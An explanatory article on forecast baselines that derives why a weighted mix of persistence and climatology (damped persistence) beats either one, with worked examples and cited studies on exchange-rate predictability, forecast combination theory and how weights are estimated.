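The r = 0.5 rule is for squared error, so it may not hold in a test scored by MAE. It does hold for MAE when anomalies follow a bell curve, but it may not when the data are skewed. Suppose nitrogen at a station is 10 µg/L on nine days out of ten and 110 on the tenth, with the high days falling at random, so that r is 0. Climatology forecasts the mean, 20, and misses by 10 on most days and by 90 on the rest, for an MAE of 18. Persistence is right on 82% of days and wrong by 100 on the other 18%, so its MAE is also 18. Any positive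 r would give persistence the lower MAE, even though its MSE at r = 0 is twice climatology's (1,800 against 900). If climatology forecast the median, its MAE would fall to 10, and persistence would need an r above 0.44 to beat it.

Persistence does even better when forecasts are scored by category. Van den Dool and Nap divided monthly temperatures into equally likely cold, normal and warm classes and forecast that each month's class would repeat. Near the coast, these forecasts were right 10 to 15 percentage points more often than chance, even though most of the correlations on land were below 0.5.

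### When there is no normal to return to

The results so far assume that the long-run average doesn't change. If the true mean has moved by an amount b since the climatology period, climatology's MSE becomes σ² + b². Persistence's MSE doesn't change, because today's anomaly already includes the shift. The r that persistence needs to beat climatology therefore falls to ½(1 − b²/σ²). In the town, a normal that is 2 °C out of date lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.375, and one that is 4 °C out of date lowers it to zero.

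A random walk is the extreme case because it has no fixed mean, so climatology can only be an average over whatever years the forecaster chooses. If each step has variance s², persistence's MSE at a lead of L steps is Ls², which grows without limit as L increases. The average of the last n values has an MSE of about (L + n/3)s². For a forecast one month ahead, a ten-year average of monthly values has about 40 times the MSE of persistence. Averaging over a longer record increases the error here, whereas in the town it makes climatology more accurate.

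Exchange rates between major currencies behave much like this. In the classic study *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) compared the no-change forecast with three models based on economic quantities such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates, and with several purely statistical methods. They re-estimated each model every month and made forecasts up to a year ahead from November 1976 to June 1981. They even gave the economic models the actual future values of their explanatory variables. In their main comparison, no model had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any lead.

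The table gives some of their results for a version of the economic models that uses price levels instead of money supplies. Errors are RMSEs, roughly in per cent, and the right-hand columns show the best of the three models at each lead.

| Dollar exchange rate | No change, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Best economic model, 1 month | Best economic model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 3.17 | 12.98 | 3.31 | 15.25 |
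| Japanese yen | 3.70 | 18.31 | 3.70 | 20.55 |
| British pound | 2.56 | 9.96 | 2.57 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted average | 1.99 | 8.65 | 2.18 | 9.45 |

The no-change forecast was the hardest to beat, but an error of 18% is still large. Its twelve-month errors were 3.9 to 4.9 times its one-month errors, somewhat more than the factor of √12, or about 3.5, that a pure random walk implies. Meese and Rogoff thought that exchange rates probably do not follow a random walk exactly. An estimated model can still lose to the no-change forecast, which has no coefficients to estimate, because errors in the model's coefficients may add more forecast error than capturing the small real pattern removes.

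In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff replaced the estimated coefficients with a range of values from economic theory and earlier studies. The models still failed to beat persistence at leads of up to a year, though they occasionally did at longer leads.

### Exchange rates since 1983

Later work has found exceptions but no general method for beating the no-change forecast at short horizons. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, found no model that consistently beat it on squared error, though some predicted the direction of change better. Models that worked for one currency and period often failed in another. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, improved forecasts by pooling countries and forecasting further ahead. According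 to *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction* (2026), four decades of research have found extensive evidence of predictability at longer horizons but only scattered evidence at short ones. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors and concluded that certain types of model can beat the random walk.

Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a model including global risk and demand for liquid assets fits the dollar's movements much better now than in the 1970s and 1980s. They credit inflation targeting by central banks for the improvement. They measured how well the model explains past exchange rates, which is a weaker test than forecasting future ones.

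Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, report one of the stronger successes. They let the coefficients of seven economic models drift, jump or switch off, so that a model can fall back on the no-change forecast when its predictors stop working. For the pound against the dollar from November 2000 to June 2017, these models had smaller RMSEs than the random walk, while versions with fixed coefficients generally did not. Results were similar for the Canadian dollar and the yen.

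Added complexity alone does not ensure that a model beats a no-change forecast. *Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2025; revised June 2026) tested a regression with 12,000 features on eight currencies. When there was little training data, its squared error was up to 97% lower than that of ordinary regression. But its average skill across the currencies relative to no change was below zero at every setting. It was significantly better than no change for only three currencies (the Australian dollar, Swiss franc and yen) with one set of predictors, and for only the yen with the other.

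Using monthly averages can also make exchange rates look predictable. Meese and Rogoff warned that if a daily rate follows a random walk, successive changes in its monthly average are positively correlated, so they used rates from a single day each month where they could. Under the same random walk, forecasting next month's average from the last day's rate has about half the MSE of forecasting it from last month's average. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, used monthly averages of the US–Canadian dollar rate and took last month's average as their no-change forecast. Four tree-based methods failed to beat it significantly, but linear regression did (p = 0.007). Because the test used that baseline and covered only 18 months, the result is weak evidence on whether the exchange rate itself is predictable.

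Exchange rates averaged across currencies may be more predictable than rates between two currencies. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* examines effective exchange rates, which measure a currency against a basket of others, using daily data as they were available at the time. Unlike rates between two currencies, the daily effective rates did not behave like random walks, and were predictable in up to half of the countries.

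## Why can a weighted combination beat both?

In the imaginary town, the average outcome lies between the persistence forecast and the climatology forecast, so a forecast that also lies between them should do better than either. The simplest way to make one is a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = w\,P + (1 - w)\,C$$

The combined forecast is wP + (1 − w)C, where P is the persistence forecast, C is the climatology forecast, and w is the weight on persistence. A weight of 1 gives persistence and a weight of 0 gives climatology. Suppose a forecaster tries every weight from 0 to 1 on past data and keeps the one with the smallest mean squared error. The two original forecasts are among the candidates, so the chosen combination cannot have a larger error on those data than either of them. It may only tie with the better one, and it may do worse on new data.

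In practice, a weighted combination usually beats both forecasts. Suppose persistence forecasts 21 °C for tomorrow, climatology forecasts 15 °C, and the actual temperature is equally likely to be 14, 18 or 22 °C. Persistence misses by 7, 3 or 1 °C and climatology by 1, 3 or 7 °C, so both have an MSE of 19.7. An equal mix forecasts 18 °C and misses by 4, 0 or 4 °C, for an MSE of 10.7. When the outcome is 18 °C, the two forecasts miss in opposite directions and their errors cancel. When it is 14 or 22 °C, the mix does worse than one forecast and better than the other, but it avoids the 7-degree misses, which count heavily once squared.

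### The weight with the smallest error

In terms of anomalies, the mix forecasts w times today's anomaly, a_t. Under the same assumptions as in the comparison of persistence with climatology, its error is

$$MSE(w) = E\left[(a_{t+L} - w\,a_t)^2\right] = \sigma^2(1 - 2wr + w^2) = \sigma^2\left[(1 - r^2) + (w - r)^2\right]$$

The term 1 − r² does not depend on the weight. The term (w − r)² is zero when w equals r and positive otherwise. The best weight on persistence is therefore the autocorrelation itself, and the smallest error is

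$$MSE_{mix} = \sigma^2(1 - r^2)$$

Setting w to 0 or 1 gives back the errors of climatology, σ², and persistence, 2σ²(1 − r). In the town, the results are:

| Lead time | Best weight (r) | Forecast after today's 21 °C | Mix MSE (°C²) | Persistence MSE (°C²) | Climatology MSE (°C²) | Reduction from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7 | 19.2 °C | 8.16 | 9.6 | 16 | 15% |
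| 3 days | 0.35 | 17.1 °C | 14.04 | 20.8 | 16 | 12% |
| 7 days | 0.1 | 15.6 °C | 15.84 | 28.8 | 16 | 1% |

Climatologists and oceanographers call this forecast damped persistence, because it shrinks today's anomaly before carrying it forward. It is also called CLIPER, short for climatology and persistence, though that name usually refers to a version fitted by regression. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had shown by the early 1960s that such a combination is more accurate than either one alone.

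*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) derives the same weight from a model of the process. The model, a first-order autoregression, assumes that the future anomaly is a fraction α of the present anomaly plus unpredictable noise. Setting α = 1 gives persistence, and setting α = 0 gives climatology. Multiplying the equation by the present anomaly and averaging removes the noise and leaves α = r.

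The weight does not have to be optimal for the mix to beat both forecasts. It only has to lie between 0 and 1 and also between 2r − 1 and 2r. For the town's one-day forecast, any weight between 0.4 and 1 beats both. An equal mix beats both whenever r is between 0.25 and 0.75. In the town, its one-day MSE is 8.8, not far above the minimum of 8.16.

### Keeping the part that lasts

Suppose each day's anomaly is the sum of two parts. One part is the same today and tomorrow, such as the warmth of the sea nearby. The other comes and goes within the day, such as a gap in the clouds at the time of measurement. If the two parts are unrelated, r is the share of the variance that belongs to the lasting part. With r = 0.7 and a variance of 16, the lasting part has a variance of 11.2 and the passing part 4.8. Each forecast's error then splits into three pieces:

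| Forecast | Tomorrow's passing part | Today's passing part, carried forward | Lasting part left out | MSE (°C²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 4.8 | 0 | 11.2 | 16 |
| Persistence | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Mix, w = 0.7 | 4.8 | 2.35 | 1.01 | 8.16 |

None of these forecasts can avoid the error from tomorrow's passing part. Persistence adds more error by treating today's passing weather as lasting. Climatology ignores today's weather, including the part that will still be there tomorrow. A forecaster who could measure the lasting part separately would use it as the forecast, with an MSE of 4.8. A single temperature reading doesn't separate the two parts, so the best available choice is to keep a fraction of the whole anomaly.

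At weight w, the carried-forward error is 4.8w² and the left-out error is 11.2(1 − w)². Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.9 cuts the carried-forward error by 0.91 and adds only 0.11 to the left-out error. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 cuts the left-out error by 2.13 and adds 0.05 to the carried-forward error. A small step away from either extreme always reduces the total error unless r is exactly 0 or 1.

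Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean. Days that are 6 °C above normal tend to owe their warmth partly to lasting conditions and partly to chance, and the chance part does not carry over. The next day is still warm, but on average only 4.2 °C above normal. If the town's temperatures follow a bell curve, though, about one such day in four is followed by an even warmer day.

Measurement error, like passing weather, lowers the best weight on a reading. If the town's thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the best weight falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

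### When the gain is largest

When r is below 0.5, climatology has a lower MSE than persistence, and the mix reduces that MSE by a fraction r². Above 0.5, persistence has the lower MSE, and the mix reduces it by a fraction (1 − r)/2. Both fractions equal 0.25 at r = 0.5, so the gain over the better forecast is at most 25% of MSE, or 13% of RMSE. The gain shrinks to zero as r approaches 0 or 1.

The gain therefore peaks where the two forecasts are equally good. Two days ahead in the town, r is 0.49, and the MSE is 16 for climatology, 16.3 for persistence and 12.2 for the mix. Choosing the better of the two forecasts at that lead would barely reduce the MSE, but combining them would cut it by 24%.

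*HClimRep-Ocean* (Nowak, Koldunov and colleagues, 2026) used damped persistence as a baseline for a neural network that imitates a simulation of the global ocean. The weight on the latest anomaly of sea-surface temperature was 0.98 at one day, 0.60 at 15 days and 0.43 at 30 days. For surface currents, the weight fell from 0.69 to 0.13 within two weeks. At a weight of 0.13, the formula gives damped persistence an MSE less than 2% below that of climatology.

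Nowak and colleagues' temperature results fit the formula closely. The RMSE of damped persistence was 0.532 °C at 15 days and 0.598 °C at 30 days. Dividing each by √(1 − w²) gives implied climatology errors of 0.665 °C and 0.662 °C, which nearly match, as they should, because climatology's error should be the same at every lead. The agreement is better evidence for the algebra than for the mix's value in real use, because they tuned the damping on the same simulated year that they used for scoring. Even so, the neural network had a larger temperature error than damped persistence at every lead.

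At the other end of the range, *Too Rare to Learn* (2026), a study of the Bay of Bengal, fitted a weight of 0.97 at a one-day lead. The mix's RMSE was 0.0239 in standardised units, compared with 0.0242 for persistence.

Mixing anomaly persistence with climatology corrects only the size of the forecast anomalies. The mix is no better than persistence at predicting which days will be warmer than others, because multiplying every anomaly by the same positive number leaves the forecast correlation c unchanged. In Murphy's decomposition, mixing removes persistence's penalty for anomalies of the wrong size, (1 − r)², and leaves a skill of r² against climatology.

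Like the XGBoost drought forecasts in Bangladesh, the mix is poor at forecasting extremes. Its seven-day forecasts for the town have a standard deviation of only 0.4 °C, compared with 4 °C for the real temperatures.

### Bates and Granger's formula

The general theory of combining forecasts came from economics, though Clemen (1989), in the review *Combining forecasts*, traces the idea back to Laplace in 1818. Bates and Granger started the modern literature in 1969 with *The Combination of Forecasts*. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights based on each set's past errors. They tried several ways of setting the weights and found that the combined forecasts could have a smaller MSE than either original set.

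Bates and Granger argued against the usual practice of choosing the better of two forecasts of the same thing and discarding the other. They thought this unwise for anyone who wants the best forecast, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use data that the other leaves out or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They added that a different assumption does not guarantee an improvement.

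Anomaly persistence assumes that all of today's anomaly will last, while climatology assumes that none of it will. A weighted combination can beat both because usually only part of the anomaly lasts.

The formula requires each forecast to be unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Let V_P and V_C be the error variances of the two forecasts and K the covariance of their errors. The error of the mix is w times one error plus (1 − w) times the other, so its variance is

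$$w^2 V_P + (1-w)^2 V_C + 2w(1-w)K$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{V_C - K}{V_P + V_C - 2K}$$

With minimum-variance weights, a combined forecast has an error variance no greater than that of any of its components. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, works through the proof. *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts* (1975), a technical note by J. P. Dickinson, extends the result to any number of forecasts.

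For persistence and climatology, V_P is 2σ²(1 − r) and V_C is σ². The persistence error is a_{t+L} − a_t and the climatology error is a_{t+L}, so the average of their product, K, is σ²(1 − r). Substituting these values gives

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2 - \sigma^2(1-r)}{2\sigma^2(1-r) + \sigma^2 - 2\sigma^2(1-r)} = r$$

which is the weight found above. Dividing K by the square root of V_P V_C gives the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, √((1 − r)/2). This is about 0.39 in the town at one day, 0.57 at three days and 0.67 at seven. It is never above 0.71 unless r is negative, so the errors of persistence and climatology always differ enough to leave some room for cancelling.

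The errors of the two forecasts offset each other only on days when the outcome falls between the forecasts. If temperatures follow a bell curve, this happens on about 37% of days at a lead of one day. On the other days both forecasts miss in the same direction, so the mix does worse than one of them and better than the other.

Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, analyses how the gain depends on the correlation between the forecasts' errors and the relative sizes of their error variances. When two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight on each is one half, which reduces the MSE by a fraction (1 − correlation)/2, or 50% if the errors are uncorrelated. Persistence and climatology are equally accurate at r = 0.5, where the correlation between their errors is also 0.5, so combining them gives the maximum reduction of 25%.

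Combining adds nothing when the correlation between the errors equals the smaller RMSE divided by the larger. At r = 0, climatology's RMSE is 71% of persistence's and the correlation is also 0.71, so the formula gives climatology all the weight. As r approaches 1, the errors become nearly unrelated, which would normally favour combining, but persistence's error is then so small that adding climatology helps little.

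If the correlation is higher than that ratio, the formula gives the less accurate forecast a negative weight. For persistence this happens when r is below zero, as with a quantity that tends to swing from one side of normal to the other. A weight of −0.3 turns an anomaly of +6 °C today into a forecast of −1.8 °C. If the weights must be between 0 and 1, the best mix in this case is climatology alone.

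### Mixing with last year's value

Climatology needs a long record, so a forecaster with only one or two past cycles can mix persistence with the seasonal naive forecast instead. *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes* (Voyant, Banes and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best weight on persistence in this mix is (1 + r)/2, if the mean and variance are stable and last cycle's anomaly is unrelated to the present one.

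This weight is always higher than r, because last year's value is noisier than a long average. In the town, the one-day MSE of the mix with last year's value is 8.9, only a little above the 8.16 for the mix with climatology. At three days it is 17.4, which is better than persistence (20.8) and much better than last year's value alone (32), but worse than climatology alone (16). A long record therefore helps more as lead time grows.

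### What the derivation assumes

The result w = r depends on the normal being correct. Suppose the climate has warmed and the town's normal is now 2 °C too low. Three days ahead, climatology's MSE rises from 16 to 20, while persistence's stays at 20.8. The best weight on persistence rises from 0.35 to 0.48, which gives the mix an MSE of 15.4. Keeping the old weight would give 15.7, so the mix's MSE rises less than climatology's even if nobody notices the change. For a random walk, which has no normal to return to, the best weight on persistence is 1.

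The derivation also assumes that the variance is the same on both dates. If the standard deviation is σ₁ today and σ₂ on the target date, the best weight becomes rσ₂/σ₁. For example, if σ₁ is 2.5 °C in a calm season, σ₂ is 4 °C in a variable one, and r = 0.7, the weight is 1.12, so the forecast anomaly is larger than today's. Voyant, Banes and colleagues give a version for daily and seasonal cycles and suggest limiting weights to the range from 0 to 1.

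Their version applies to raw persistence, so a change in the normal lowers the best weight on raw persistence. If r were still 0.35 after the normal had risen by 3 °C, that weight would be 0.22.

For any data with a stable mean and variance, w = r gives the smallest MSE of all forecasts that multiply today's anomaly by a fixed number, whether or not the data follow a bell curve. If they do, the relationship between today's anomaly and the expected later one is a straight line, so no other use of today's value can improve on the mix. If large anomalies fade faster than small ones, the relationship is curved, and a forecast that varies the multiple with the size of the anomaly would do better.

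Using earlier temperatures as well as today's may improve the forecast. In the town, r is 0.7 at one day and 0.49, the square of 0.7, at two. When the autocorrelation fades at this steady rate, yesterday's temperature adds nothing to a forecast that already uses today's. If r at two days were 0.6, using both days would lower the MSE from 8.16 to 7.8. Voyant, Notton and colleagues propose a reference forecast that adds one earlier value and reduces to CLIPER when the decay is steady.

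A simple mix of persistence and climatology is less suited to quantities that oscillate, because it uses only the current value and so gives the same forecast whether an anomaly is rising or falling. *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* examines a simulated Atlantic circulation that swings back and forth over decades. The best forecast for such a process uses the current rate of change as well as the current value. The error of that forecast took 7.2 years to reach half the climatological variance, compared with 4.4 years for plain persistence.

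Finally, this weight minimizes expected squared error. It also minimizes mean absolute error when the data follow a bell curve, but with skewed data, as at the imaginary nitrogen station, forecasting the median can do better on that measure. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, that the best weights also change when errors in one direction matter more than errors in the other.

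### Dropping the requirement that weights add up to one

Bates and Granger's weights add up to one, which keeps the mix unbiased if both forecasts are. Granger and Ramanathan (1984) showed that a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts can produce the weights, and they compared three versions. The version whose weights must add up to one, with no constant, gives exactly the Bates–Granger weights. Another lets the weights take any values. The most general version also adds a constant:

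$$x_{t+L} = w_0 + w_1 P_t + w_2 C_t + \text{error}$$

They concluded that this most general version is best. They found that it beat the usual practice on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, both on the data used for fitting and on later data.

The constant corrects bias. When the town's normal was 2 °C too low, the mix with weights restricted to add up to one had an MSE of 15.4 three days ahead. Adding a constant of 1.3 °C lowers the MSE to 14.04, the same as if the normal were right. The correction works only while the normal stays wrong by the same amount.

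The regression constant also brings climatology into mixes that do not include it. Suppose a regression gives persistence a weight of 0.3 and a weather model a weight of 0.5. If both forecasts are unbiased and the long-run mean is stable, the constant will equal 0.2 times that mean, which in effect gives climatology a weight of 0.2. If the two weights had to add up to one, the mix could not shrink towards the mean in this way, and its swings might be too large. Regressing outcomes on persistence alone, with a constant, gives damped persistence.

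If a regression includes both climatology and a constant, the climatology must vary through the year. A single all-year average is itself a constant, so their separate weights cannot be determined.

*Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* (Clemen, 1986) examines Granger and Ramanathan's case for dropping the restrictions that the weights sum to one and the constant is zero. The issue is efficiency, or how much a forecaster can learn from a limited record. Both restrictions hold for anomaly persistence and an accurate seasonal climatology, since the best weights are r and 1 − r and the best constant is zero. Dropping them means estimating three numbers from the same data instead of one.

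## How are the weights fitted, and how much data does that take?

The best weight on persistence equals the autocorrelation r, which a forecaster has to estimate from past data. Because the estimate is never exact, even a mix with a single weight is somewhat less accurate than it would be with the true r, though the loss shrinks as the record grows.

### The procedure

The forecaster starts by dividing the record into training years and test years. The normal for each date comes from the training years only, and the forecaster subtracts it from the observations in both sets. For each lead time L, a regression of the later anomaly on the earlier one, over all the training pairs, gives the weight:

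$$\hat w_L = \frac{\sum_t a_t\,a_{t+L}}{\sum_t a_t^2}$$

Suppose a record, far too short for real use, holds three pairs of anomalies for one day and the next: +6 and +4 °C, −2 and +1 °C, and +3 and +3 °C. The products of the pairs add up to 24 − 2 + 9 = 31, and the squares of the earlier anomalies add up to 36 + 4 + 9 = 49, so the weight is 31/49, or about 0.63. Most of both sums comes from the warmest day. In a short record, a few extreme days can largely determine the weight.

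The forecaster then keeps the weight fixed, makes forecasts for the test years, and compares their errors with those of persistence and climatology on the same dates. The training years cannot be used for this comparison, because the fitted mix's overall error there is always at least as small as either baseline's.

A short record leaves few years for testing. *LatENSO v1.0* (Panahi and Bracco, 2026) describes a system for forecasting El Niño, built with 43 years of monthly data. Panahi and Bracco divided the record into four periods of about eleven years and held out each in turn, fitting on roughly 30 of the remaining years. They discarded the 24 months next to each held-out period so that no training outcome overlapped with a test. In each round they recalculated the normals and all the forecasting coefficients, but not the neural network that compresses maps of the ocean and atmosphere,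 which they trained on the whole record.

### One weight per lead, or one rate of decay?

Fitting a separate weight for each lead time requires no assumption about how anomalies fade. If we instead assume that they fade by the same fraction each day, the weight at L days is the one-day weight raised to the power L, so only one number has to be fitted.

At long leads, a decay curve gives much less noisy weights than fitting each lead directly. Suppose the imaginary town's anomalies do fade by 30% a day, and the forecaster has 1,000 consecutive days of data. The true weight at seven days is 0.08. By the usual large-sample formulas, a weight fitted directly at that lead has a standard error of about 0.05, while the seventh power of the one-day weight has a standard error of about 0.02.

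Real anomalies may not fade at a constant rate. In the ocean study by Nowak and colleagues, a constant rate that matches the sea-temperature weight at 15 days would give a weight of 0.36 at 30 days instead of 0.43. But using 0.36 where 0.43 is best raises the MSE by only 0.6%. Free weights make sense when the record is long, and a decay curve makes sense when the record is short or the lead is long.

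A forecaster can also fit separate weights for each season, but this divides the data further. Panahi and Bracco's system starts from a simple regression on four measured quantities, with five coefficients at each lead. Letting the coefficients vary through the year raised the number to 25. In all four rounds of tests within the training data, the seasonal version was better at leads of three to nine months and worse at ten to eighteen. Over all leads combined, it was better in only one round, so they kept the simpler regression. They attribute the poorer long-lead results to overfitting, meaning that the extra coefficients fitted chance patterns in the training years.

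### What estimation costs

Each training pair consists of a predictable part, r times the earlier anomaly, and an unpredictable part e with variance σ²(1 − r²). Substituting this into the formula for the weight gives

$$\hat w - r = \frac{\sum_t a_t\,e_t}{\sum_t a_t^2}$$

With n independent pairs, the denominator is about nσ² and the numerator has a variance of nσ⁴(1 − r²). The variance of the fitted weight is therefore about (1 − r²)/n. A weight that misses r adds σ²(w − r)² to the MSE, so on new data the fitted mix has an average MSE of

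$$\sigma^2(1-r^2)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Estimating the weights from n pairs thus raises the MSE of the best mix by a fraction 1/n. With 20 pairs, the town's one-day MSE would be about 8.6 instead of 8.16, still well below the 9.6 of persistence.

Comparing this expression with the MSE of each rival shows how many pairs the fitted mix needs:

- It beats climatology when n exceeds (1 − r²)/r².
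- It beats persistence when n exceeds (1 + r)/(1 − r).
- It beats an equal mix when n exceeds (1 − r²)/(r − 0.5)².

| r | Pairs needed to beat climatology | Pairs needed to beat persistence | Pairs needed to beat an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 2 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | never |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.9 | under 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.97 | under 1 | 66 | under 1 |

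Beating both naive forecasts takes the least data when they are about equally good and the most when one is nearly perfect or nearly useless. At r = 0.97 the mix can gain little over persistence, and a small error in the weight cancels that gain. At r = 0.1 the same is true of its gain over climatology. Keeping nine-tenths of the possible gain takes ten times as many pairs as breaking even, or about 660 at r = 0.97.

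The thresholds are approximate. For bell-curve data and a regression without a constant, the exact variance is (1 − r²)/(n − 2), which raises every threshold by two pairs. The thresholds also apply to the average over many possible training records, so a single record can give a different result.

Consecutive observations usually provide less information than independent ones, and how much less depends on the lead. If the town's anomalies fade by a steady 30% a day, consecutive pairs provide as much information as independent ones at one day ahead, because each day's unforeseen change is independent of the last. At three days ahead, neighbouring forecasts overlap, so each pair provides about half as much information as an independent one. At seven days, it provides about a third as much.

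Monthly records are much more likely to be too short. Fifty years of Dutch temperatures, like those that van den Dool and Nap used, contain only 50 pairs for each calendar month. That is plenty at the end of winter, when r was about 0.4 at De Bilt and the fitted mix needs only five pairs to beat climatology. In a month with an r of 0.1, the mix would on average do worse than climatology.

### A worked case from the Bay of Bengal

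*Too Rare to Learn* mainly tests whether a neural network forecasts the sea better when given a cyclone's location, but it also fits a mix of persistence and climatology as a check. The forecasts are of surface temperature and salinity one day ahead. Its author, Sumaiya Islam, set aside 15 whole cyclones, with a week on either side of each, which gave 272 test forecasts. Islam computed the climatology from training days only, smoothed it over 15 days, and fitted the weight on 594 separate forecasts from cyclone-free periods.

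The fitted weight on persistence was 0.97. In the test forecasts, the mix had an RMSE of 0.0239, barely better than persistence at 0.0242. Climatology's RMSE was 0.0929.

These errors agree closely with the formulas. The ratio of persistence's error to climatology's implies that r was about 0.966 on the test forecasts, and at that r the best mix should have an RMSE of 0.0240. The weight also carried over well from calm periods to the weeks around cyclones.

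It is harder to judge whether 594 forecasts were enough, because they came from only 33 blocks of 21 consecutive days. If each block counted as one independent pair, the sample would be half the 66 needed at r = 0.97, and errors in the fitted weights would lose twice as much accuracy as the mix could gain over persistence. If all 594 forecasts counted as independent, the loss would be about a ninth of the gain. Each forecast also covers a whole map, which adds information, although neighbouring points are largely redundant.

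The gain was only 1% of RMSE over 15 storms, and Islam gives no confidence interval for it, so it could easily be luck. The neural network without cyclone information had 5% to 16% less error than persistence, depending on the training run.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have repeatedly found that plain averages of forecasts do as well as or better than combinations with estimated optimal weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

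Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, formed 9,015 groups of three people from a long-running US survey of professional forecasters. The members of each group had forecast real GDP in at least 15 of the same quarters. For each group, he estimated the best weights from the first two-thirds of those quarters and scored them on the rest. The estimated weights always beat the plain average in the quarters used for fitting, as they must, but they lost to it in more than half of the groups in the later quarters.

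Estimation error is the usual explanation. Smith and Wallis (2009) argued that when the best weights are equal, estimating them can only add noise. The effect is small, but they thought it enough to explain the puzzle. Claeskens and others (2016) quantified the noise. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, restate the 2016 result that estimating the weight adds noise equal to the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. For persistence and climatology, that difference is today's anomaly, with variance σ², so the added noise is σ²(1 − r²)/n, as derived above.

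Noise in the weights matters only if the possible gain from better weights is small, and Elliott explains why it is. Professional forecasters mostly have similar error variances, and their errors are strongly correlated because the same surprises affect all of them, so equal weights are nearly optimal. He estimates that fitting weights for m forecasts over T periods causes a proportional loss of accuracy of about (m − 1)/T. His smallest groups had ten quarters for fitting three weights, so the loss was roughly 20%, and the gain from better weights had to exceed that.

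Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to how researchers build and test the mixes. They show that when the individual models are fitted first and the weights afterwards, as is usual, the standard tests have little power to tell a fitted mix from an equally weighted one. In their simulations, with half of each sample used for fitting, the best weight was 0.25, but the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. They recommend estimating the models and weights together where feasible.

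This explains why studies so often find no significant difference, but not why the plain average had the smaller error in most of Elliott's groups. The remedy also helps little here, because persistence has no coefficients to estimate and climatology has only its averages.

Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, seem to contradict the explanation based on noisy weights. They prove that in large samples, chance variation in a mix's accuracy comes from estimating the models, and that estimating the weights adds nothing at first order. They present this result as contrary to the analysis by Claeskens and others.

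The two results are compatible for a mix of persistence and climatology. The MSE curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small error in the weight barely reduces accuracy, and that loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Chance variation from the models' coefficients typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so it is the larger effect in large samples, but ten quarters of data is not a large sample.

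### Does the puzzle apply to persistence and climatology?

An equal mix works well only when persistence and climatology are about equally accurate, which means r is near 0.5. At r = 0.6, a fitted weight needs 64 independent pairs to overtake the equal mix. For forecasts three days ahead in the town, where r is 0.35, the equal mix has an MSE of 14.4, against 14.04 for the best weight, so a forecaster with a month of data may as well use the equal mix.

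Equal weights are a poor choice when the best weights are far from equal. In the Bay of Bengal, an equal mix would have had an RMSE of about 0.05, twice that of persistence.

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, explain this by separating two aims. The aim should be to match the best forecast when it is already about as good as any mix, and to improve on all the forecasts when they have different faults that a mix can reduce. The first case arises, for example, when one forecast uses the correct predictor and the other is the historical mean. The best weight on the mean is then zero in a large sample. If the predictor explains half of the variance, an equal mix has an MSE 25% higher than the good forecast alone.

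The historical mean is a climatology, and damped persistence can serve as the good forecast, because the regression has already shrunk it towards normal by the right amount. Averaging it with climatology would shrink it a second time.

Qian and colleagues also doubt that plain averages are as robust as their reputation suggests, because researchers usually discard poor forecasts before averaging the rest, and survey forecasters vet their own. They add that poor results from plain averages may get less attention in print. Persistence and climatology aren't screened beforehand. Either can be very poor at a given lead time, and the only way to tell which is to check past errors.

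### How flat the optimum is

A weight w that differs from r raises the MSE above its minimum by a fraction (w − r)²/(1 − r²). In the town at one day ahead, where r is 0.7, any weight between 0.6 and 0.8 keeps the MSE within 2% of the minimum. The MSE rises faster when r is close to 1. At r = 0.97, a weight of 0.87 is also off by 0.1 but raises the MSE by 17%.

Panahi and Bracco found a similarly flat optimum in a more complicated mix. Their El Niño system adds a machine-learned correction to the simple regression forecast described above. They measured accuracy by the forecast correlation c, averaged over leads of one to eighteen months:

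| Share of the correction added | Forecast correlation, c |
|---|---|
| None (the regression alone) | 0.565 |
| 0.25 (the share they used) | 0.619 |
| 0.31 (the best share) | 0.621 |
| All of it | 0.531 |

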